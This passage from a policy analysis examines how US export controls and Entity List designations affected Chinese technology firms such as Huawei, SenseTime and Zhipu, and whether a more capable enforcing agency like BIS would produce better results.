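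The companies' reported revenues, in billions of yuan, show no common pattern of decline. Huawei, which BIS listed five months earlier, is included for comparison.

| Company | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | 7.9 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| SenseTime | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Huawei | 721 | 859 | 637 | 862 |

iFlytek nearly tripled its revenue in six years. It sells mainly to Chinese schools, businesses and public bodies, and its shares already traded in Shenzhen, so it needed neither American customers nor American investors. It did lose a research partner when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended a collaboration early in 2020. It later turned to Huawei's chips to train its Spark language models.

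SenseTime grew for two years after it was blacklisted and then shrank. Much of the fall in 2022 came from lower sales of surveillance systems to Chinese cities, which had less money to spend during the pandemic and the property slump. Its research spending still rose from about 1.9 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.1 billion in 2024, more than its revenue that year. By then generative AI had replaced surveillance as its largest business.

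The United States also tried to restrict SenseTime's funding. In December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, just as SenseTime was about to sell up to $767 million of shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime postponed the sale by a few weeks and excluded American buyers, but still raised about $740 million before the end of the month, with help from Chinese state-backed funds.

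Megvii, a Chinese facial recognition company, applied to sell shares in Hong Kong shortly before the United States blacklisted it, and the application lapsed in early 2020. It then applied in Shanghai, where it waited more than three years before withdrawing in November 2024. The blacklist probably damaged the Hong Kong sale, but it doesn't easily explain the failure in Shanghai, where American investors mattered little. Megvii was also losing money, and the facial recognition market had become crowded.

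Putting a company on the Entity List doesn't restrict where its engineers work next. Yan Junjie, a vice-president of SenseTime, which was on the list, left to found MiniMax in late 2021. MiniMax was not listed when it began, and it became one of China's leading developers of language models. If a blacklist drives good researchers from a surveillance firm to a start-up building general AI, it may hurt the firm without slowing the country's AI development.

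### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei suffered far more than the AI companies, but not immediately. BIS listed it in May 2019, and its revenue still grew by 19 per cent that year and by 4 per cent in 2020. Revenue then fell by 29 per cent in 2021, after BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in 2020 and cut Huawei off from TSMC. Phone shipments fell from about 240 million in 2019 to roughly 35 million in 2021, although part of that decline came from selling the Honor brand.

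Had revenue merely stayed at its 2020 level of 891 billion yuan, Huawei would have taken in about 690 billion yuan more over the next three years:

254 + 249 + 187 = 690

Huawei's estimated lost sales come to about $100 billion. The estimate includes sales that moved to Honor, which would have continued under another owner, but leaves out any growth Huawei would have had without the restrictions. US officials also limited the damage by granting export licences. Between November 2020 and April 2021 alone, they approved exports to Huawei worth about $61 billion, though licences don't always lead to sales.

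Huawei recovered mainly in China. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was within about 3 per cent of the 2020 peak. Its annual research spending rose from about 102 billion yuan in 2018 to 180 billion in 2024. Three-quarters of the TIES cases with known end dates ended within 2.7 years, whereas Huawei has had more than seven years to adapt.

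Whether Huawei's listing succeeded depends on the aim it is judged against. It badly damaged the company's phone business and forced it to give up TSMC's best processes, which still limits its AI chips. But it also gave Huawei, China's most capable technology company, a strong reason to build the supply chain it now shares with other Chinese developers.

### Zhipu and the effect of a late listing

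BIS listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, in January 2025, saying its AI research helped to modernise China's military. The company released GLM-4.5 six months later and GLM-5 early in 2026. It also raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. That month it released an image model, GLM-Image, which it said it had trained entirely on Huawei chips. An image model is a much smaller project than a leading language model, so this is only modest evidence that Zhipu could manage without Nvidia's chips.

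In the American government's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier than DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek was not on the Entity List when BIS added Zhipu. Two models are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no sign in these results that the listing set Zhipu back relative to its Chinese competitors.

The timing may explain why. By 2025, BIS already restricted advanced chips for every company in China, so putting Zhipu on the list added less than it had for Huawei in 2019. The listing mainly affected weaker chips, software and other American goods that Zhipu could otherwise have bought without a licence. It may also have discouraged foreign customers and partners, an effect that would be easy to miss in a test of the models.

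### Why patents are a weak measure of the damage

Individual companies can do well or badly for many reasons, so economists prefer to compare groups of listed and unlisted firms. A common method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among unlisted firms from the change among listed ones:

effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before)

If listed firms go from 100 patents a year to 130 while similar unlisted firms go from 100 to 150, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 patents a year. This assumes that patenting would have grown equally in both groups without the listings, which is doubtful because BIS chooses companies for their strength in sensitive technologies.

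Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers also drop some unlisted firms, which may hurt those firms too. If losing suppliers held the unlisted firms in the example to 120 patents, the same calculation would show a gain of 10 for the listed firms, even though the policy had hurt both groups. A positive estimate could therefore mean that the listing spurred innovation, or that it led suppliers to drop firms in the comparison group.

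Patents are a flawed measure of research. For many years, Chinese local governments paid for patents, which encouraged companies to file weak ones. Companies may also keep their best methods secret, especially in AI, where outsiders can't easily detect a training technique. And engineers can patent replacements for American parts even if they are worse than the originals, so a blacklisted company could double its patents while its products fell further behind.

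This also complicates Liu and colleagues' finding that Chinese firms innovated more after the 2007 export rule. Test results for finished models and the quality of finished chips are better measures of whether research succeeded.

### Effects on Chinese policy

The listings had much less effect on the Chinese state than on some of the companies. In December 2019, two months after BIS listed SenseTime and the others, officials in Xinjiang announced that everyone in the region's "vocational training" centres had graduated. Researchers and journalists found that many detainees had instead been sent to prison or to assigned factory jobs. Beijing was also under pressure from foreign governments and the press, so even the closure of some centres is weak evidence that the blacklist worked.

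On AI, Beijing did the opposite of what a coercive policy would seek. It kept its 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in August 2025 it adopted an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through most of the economy. It also created its own blacklists, and in October 2025 it listed TechInsights, which takes apart Huawei's chips.

The clearest concession linked to a listing concerned the drug fentanyl, not AI. In 2020 BIS listed a forensic science institute run by China's police ministry, also over abuses in Xinjiang. It removed the institute in November 2023, when Beijing agreed to resume cooperation against fentanyl. Beijing had suspended that cooperation the year before, so the United States was partly regaining something it had recently lost. The demand was modest and the relief was specific, broadly in line with research on sanctions, but the United States gave up a human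 rights penalty in exchange.

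## Whether the competence of the intervening body changes the result

Some failures of export controls look like mistakes that more capable officials would have avoided. About a month after BIS published its October 2022 rule, Nvidia announced a chip that fell outside it. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave Anthropic an order that was meant to restrict foreigners but cut off American customers too. If incompetence explains such failures, a government with the same aims could get better results from a better-equipped agency.

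A principal is the body that decides on an intervention and answers for it. If its competence changes the result, a specialised principal with technical knowledge, intelligence about the target, enforcement staff and a steady mandate should write rules with fewer gaps, reverse them less often and do less harm to bystanders than one without these advantages. The claim is wrong if generalists' rules do equally well, or if a well-equipped agency's results depend mainly on what its political leaders want.

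### What delegation buys

Political scientists study this choice with principal-agent theory, in which a principal hands a decision to an agent who knows more but may want something different. A simple version measures the principal's loss as the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wanted:

principal decides alone: expected loss = σ²

agent decides: loss = b²

Here σ is the typical size of the principal's error, and b is the distance between the outcomes that the principal and the agent prefer. The principal does better by delegating if b is smaller than σ. Suppose a minister would typically misjudge a chip threshold by 30 per cent. The minister should let an expert agency set it, provided the agency's preferred threshold is less than 30 per cent away from the minister's ideal.

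An agency's aims can move away from its principal's over time, which is called drift, and the firms it regulates can win it over, which is called capture. Principals guard against both by auditing the agency and having other agencies review its decisions. In American export licensing, the Defense, Energy and State Departments review applications alongside BIS.

The model also assumes that the principal has a settled aim. If leaders alternate between delaying China and selling to it, even a perfectly informed agency won't know which aim to pursue.

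### What BIS has to work with

BIS is small for the job it does. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, shows that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, rising by $97 million. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025), the bureau had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016.

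Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported that the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS in March 2025, or 10.5 per cent of its budget. The administration later asked Congress for a record $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes the $450 million as a 91.5 per cent increase, which implies a current budget of about $235 million. In late 2026, Nvidia earned as much revenue as that current budget every four and a half hours. The request would also raise the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to more than 65.

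| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Funded positions | 403 in 2013 | 585 in 2024 |
| Licence applications processed | Nearly 38,000 in 2023 | 30,500 in 2025 |
| Average processing time | 38 days in 2023 | 62 days in 2025 |
| Additions to the Entity List | 465 in 2023 | 142 in 2025 |
| Penalties in BIS cases | $16 million in 2024 | $324 million in 2025 |

Several of the licensing figures come from a July 2026 letter by Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, who cites BIS's annual reports and press accounts. She says staff numbers fell by about a fifth, but that figure covers the whole Commerce Department, so it doesn't show how many people BIS lost.

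Kate Koren, a former BIS official, blames the delays on confused policy after Trump met Xi in October 2025, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). That can't be the whole explanation, because chip licences for allies such as Canada and Japan already took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

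One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had personally screened every application for fear of making a wrong decision. At the 2025 volume, he would have had about 122 applications each working day, or four minutes for each.

The rise in penalties is weaker evidence of BIS's capacity than it appears. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS collected $108 million in civil penalties in fiscal year 2025, $95 million of it from one company, Cadence.

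The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers the visits BIS officers make to buyers in China and Hong Kong to check goods after delivery. In 2024 BIS selected 174 of 1.79 million exports for these checks, or about one in 10,300. Most exports need no licence, so coverage of controlled goods was better than this ratio suggests.

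BIS followed up badly on the few checks it had ordered. Of the 642 it ordered over five years, 99 were still open months or years later, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of this from the auditors, partly because their software couldn't send reminders. The 23 missed checks covered goods worth only $1.75 million. But in 13 other cases, staff had not added the Chinese parties to a watch list after an unsatisfactory result.

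BIS therefore has more expertise than most bodies but less capacity than the hypothesis requires. If it performs badly, understaffing may be the reason.

### The Treasury's smaller and stronger office

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs financial sanctions, has a smaller staff than BIS, in the low hundreds, but gets much more help from private firms. Banks around the world need access to dollars and can face large civil penalties even for dealings they didn't know were forbidden, so they screen customers at their own expense. A chip seller has less to fear from many of BIS's end-use rules, which apply only if the seller knows where the goods are going.

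OFAC has long treated any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties as sanctioned too. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) compares this with BIS's version, the Affiliates Rule, which is still suspended.

OFAC's expertise has not always prevented collateral harm. In April 2018 it sanctioned Rusal, a Russian company that was the world's second-largest aluminium producer. Aluminium prices rose by roughly 30 per cent within two weeks, and European manufacturers feared shortages. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for ending business with Rusal, then lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after the company's main owner gave up control. The Treasury got a concession, but it had apparently misjudged how much the rest of the world depended on Rusal's metal.

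OFAC's advantage over BIS thus seems to come mostly from the dollar. A larger BIS could inspect more buyers, but it would still have no equivalent of the banks that do most of OFAC's screening.

### The 2022 chip rule and its repair

A year after issuing its first chip rule, BIS closed the link-speed gap that had let Nvidia keep selling to China. It drew on public comments when it revised the rule, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips just below the main limits. In late 2024, GAO found that BIS had also dealt with problems American firms had in complying with the chip rules, MeriTalk reported.

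Here BIS, a specialised agency, was better at fixing gaps in its rules than at foreseeing them. It corrected its mistake only after Chinese customers had bought chips equivalent to about 155,000 H100s, and the 2023 version of the rules still allowed the H20 because it did not cover memory speed.

By 2023 anyone who followed the market could see which test Nvidia had avoided, so expertise may not explain the improvement. BIS also didn't choose the aim alone, since Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains that the 2022 rule largely carried out a policy set by Jake Sullivan, then the National Security Advisor. The Biden administration also wanted American firms to keep selling less advanced chips, so part of the gap may have been a compromise.

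BIS's January 2026 rule is better evidence of how much the aim matters. By then the bureau knew how to write a tighter rule. It did limit memory speed this time, but it set the limit high enough to allow sales of the H200, which the President had already agreed to allow.

### Two letters from Commerce

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell A100s and H100s to China and Russia. BIS published its general chip rule six weeks later. Just Security notes that such private letters to chip firms have often come before wider public restrictions.

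Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic used the same kind of power but covered every foreigner in the world. He withdrew it after 18 days without turning it into a published rule. By the measures in the hypothesis, it did much worse than the Nvidia letter, because it was short-lived and harmed many people outside its target.

Lutnick also had a harder task. Nvidia knew where its chips were going, while Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. Officials had years of practice controlling chips but almost none controlling access to a model, and they believed they had to act quickly. Kessler said the decision rested on a government evaluation, so experts may have taken part.

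More technical advice could still have prevented the most obvious error. Someone who understood Anthropic's service would have foreseen that Americans would lose access too.

### A chip rule that BIS did not write

Authorship differs most clearly in the November 2026 rule on rented compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). WilmerHale reads the bureau's wording as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule.

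This rule is evidence against the idea that specialists like those at BIS write tighter rules, because it addressed rental, the largest gap in the chip controls, which BIS had left open for three years. It also includes careful defences against evasion. For example, exporters must find out who ultimately owns a data centre's customers, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to rent through a spin-off.

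The drafting was weaker elsewhere. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define the "significant volume" of compute that obliges an existing data centre to get a licence, or make clear whether an operator must add together the compute that separate Chinese customers use.

An existing data centre operator must also obtain the licence within 90 days, not just apply for it. BIS took 62 days on average to process a licence in 2025, and some American exporters to China have waited more than a year. An operator that applies promptly may therefore still miss the deadline because BIS has not processed its application in time.

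National Law Review notes a more surprising gap, that the rule doesn't cover compute rented from a data centre inside the United States. Chips installed there never left the country, so nothing is exported. This may be a limit of the law rather than an oversight, but it means the rule stops Chinese firms from renting compute in Malaysia and not in Virginia.

Holland & Knight also warns of immediate collateral disruption for advanced chip designers based in Israel, which is not among the countries whose designers can qualify for easier treatment. Only designers that BIS has already approved individually can avoid it.

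It is hard to credit or blame the people who wrote the rule, because the administration issued it in November 2026 during a scandal over alleged chip diversion, when officials were under pressure to act quickly. BIS had supported a bill to control rental, so it may have understood the gap but doubted its legal power to close it. If a court upholds the rule, BIS was too cautious, but if the rule is struck down, BIS's experience was worth more than the outsiders' determination.

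### The delay over Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, of helping to divert Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, relayed in Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department then took the lead on a criminal investigation.

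Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). That was 17 months after the inspection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained publicly that his own department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative all favoured listing the company but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*.

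IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, citing Axios, says that officials had urged Lutnick to act on Megaspeed since autumn 2025. Unnamed sources claim that he resisted because a listing could worsen trade tensions with China, and that Kessler left the decision to him. Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick about the company at a White House meeting. The sources may have wanted Commerce to take the blame.

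Thin evidence is a more plausible defence of the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed than a wish to avoid alerting a suspect, because the company had known about the inquiry since its chief executive's interview. Megaspeed says that BIS, the Malaysian authorities and Nvidia all found no violation, though none of them has publicly confirmed this. The delay also mattered less because Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

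Still, BIS had found the suspicious activity, sent agents and obtained records, so a shortage of skill or staff doesn't easily explain the delay. The delay also seems to have been part of a pattern. Warren cites a Reuters report that officials held off blacklisting more than 100 companies they had identified as security risks.

James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told The Cipher Brief that the United States could reduce chip smuggling to negligible levels if it had the political will. The Megaspeed case supports his emphasis on will, but he underrates the practical difficulty, because an agency with 25 officers abroad and a backlog of unfinished checks can't stop smuggling just by deciding to.

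### Why the rules were reversed

BIS's rules changed direction much more often after January 2025.

| Measure | Time until reversal or suspension | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 4 months | A new president |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | 3 months | A decision to resume sales during trade talks |
| Licences for chip-design software | About 6 weeks | A deal on rare earth magnets |
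| Affiliates Rule | About 6 weeks | The truce agreed in Busan |

In each case the decisive change was political. BIS had found no technical fault that forced it to withdraw the rule. The same bureau had issued the October 2022 controls, whose main chip threshold has lasted more than four years. Departures of experienced staff may have made the later rules worse, but they don't explain why the US government withdrew them after bargaining with China.

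Commerce also ended the AI Diffusion Rule clumsily. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but didn't formally repeal it until November 2026. In May 2026, GAO issued a legal decision on the announcement, and the law firm Pillsbury then advised that the rule still legally applied. Companies were left to judge the risk of ignoring it, an uncertainty that better administration could have prevented.

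### Satellites under two departments

Satellite exports come closer to a real test, because the United States moved licensing between two departments. After a Chinese rocket launch failed in 1996, American satellite makers helped investigate, and a congressional inquiry concluded that they had passed on information useful for missiles. Congress transferred the licensing of commercial satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department in March 1999. State licensed them as munitions and tightly controlled parts and technical discussions with foreign customers.

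The American share of the market then fell from about two-thirds or more in the late 1990s to between 25% and 50% ten years later, according to common industry and government estimates, which vary with what they count. A European manufacturer sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and some flew on Chinese rockets. American technology stayed off those rockets more reliably, but China continued to sell launches.

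The move to State didn't cause the whole decline. Demand slumped around 2000 after Iridium and other satellite telephone companies went bankrupt, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. Licensing of most commercial satellites returned to Commerce in 2014, but the recovery is just as hard to measure because orders for large communications satellites soon fell worldwide, and SpaceX later began building thousands of small ones for itself.

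State's officials were themselves experts in arms exports, but the two departments had different priorities. Because Congress had written its choice into law, officials couldn't remove harmless satellites from the munitions list until Congress changed the law in 2013. The mandate was extremely steady, but this also made a costly rule harder to correct, so the hypothesis should include steadiness only when the rule is good to begin with.

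### Inspectors in Iraq and a computer worm in Iran

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations combined trade sanctions on Iraq with weapons inspections. The specialist inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. They also used suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in one year, far more than its hospitals needed. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents.

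Diplomats from the Security Council's member states oversaw the trade sanctions on Iraq. A later UN inquiry found that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let it sell oil to buy civilian goods. Iraq earned about $11 billion more by smuggling. Ordinary Iraqis suffered severe shortages, although researchers dispute how many died as a result.

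The inspectors achieved more with less harm, as the hypothesis predicts. But checking weapons sites is a narrower task than policing a country's trade, and the threat of military force helped the inspectors get in. Sanctions also limited the money and parts Iraq could use to rebuild what the inspectors destroyed.

The inspectors' expertise did not decide how the intervention in Iraq ended. In early 2003 they reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and no chemical or biological stockpiles, though they couldn't account for some old material. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, and later found no stockpiles in their own search.

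Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is an example of an intervention by intelligence agencies. Press investigations attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially confirmed this. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, and Iran replaced about 1,000 machines around that time. Some officials claimed that the wider sabotage campaign delayed Iran by up to two years, while some analysts think the worm caused little delay because Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. Iran's centrifuges often failed without sabotage, so the worm's effect is hard to isolate. The worm also infected many computers outside Iran, even though its designers clearly knew a great deal about their target.

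### The case for leaving decisions to politicians

Koren describes two possible policies, putting national security first or promoting American sales, and says that switching between them has confused BIS. The choice depends on how much a country values delay, income and relations with China, so engineering knowledge can't settle it. Elected leaders have a better claim to make that choice than licensing officers do.

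Senior politicians can also bargain across issues. BIS can't offer lower tariffs or demand rare earth magnets, but a president can do both, as Trump did in Busan. He may not have got a good deal, but an agency that could never lift its controls would have had nothing to bargain with.

Critics of specialised agencies also worry that these agencies come to favour the firms they license. BIS approved 85 per cent of applications in 2023, but this is weak evidence of leniency because exporters rarely apply when they expect a refusal. GAO's findings are more troubling, because officials at other agencies told it that BIS sometimes removed licence conditions without consulting them. The officials thought this increased the risk to national security.

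Capture describes the BIS of 2026 less well. Exporters mostly complain of delay, and Powers (2026) finds in *Mind the Gap* that the bureau is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. The way BIS's leaders measure success creates a different risk. Lutnick told Congress that enforcement agents bring in three to ten times their cost in fines. An agency judged by the fines it collects has a reason to pursue large American companies that can pay and to neglect smugglers' shell companies that will disappear.

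### What the evidence supports, and how to test it

The cases support only part of the hypothesis. Technical knowledge helped BIS repair the 2022 rule and would probably have made the order to Anthropic less damaging. More officers and better records would help BIS find diverted goods. But rules were reversed and Megaspeed went unlisted mainly because political leaders had other priorities. The rule on rented compute suggests that determined outsiders can close a gap that specialists left open, although they may write a less workable rule.

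These few cases were chosen because they attracted attention. A better study would take every BIS rule since 2018 and record how long it took for a legal workaround to appear, how often officials had to correct the text, and how long the rule lasted. Reviewers could score these results without knowing who had drafted each rule. The study would also need to compare rules of similar political importance, since presidents are more likely to interfere with the important ones.

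The planned expansion of BIS offers an even better test of enforcement capacity. If Congress pays for 40 more officers abroad, BIS could send them to a randomly chosen half of the high-risk countries in the first year and to the rest a year later. Researchers could then see whether the gap between China's recorded server imports and its neighbours' recorded exports narrowed sooner for the countries that received officers first. With so few countries, though, only a large effect would be clear.

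BIS could also choose some of its inspections at random instead of always picking suspicious buyers. If officers visited 200 randomly chosen buyers of AI servers and found equipment missing at ten, the true rate of missing equipment would probably be between about 3 and 9 per cent. That would replace some of the guesswork in current estimates of smuggling, and repeating the inspections each year would show whether a larger BIS was making any difference.
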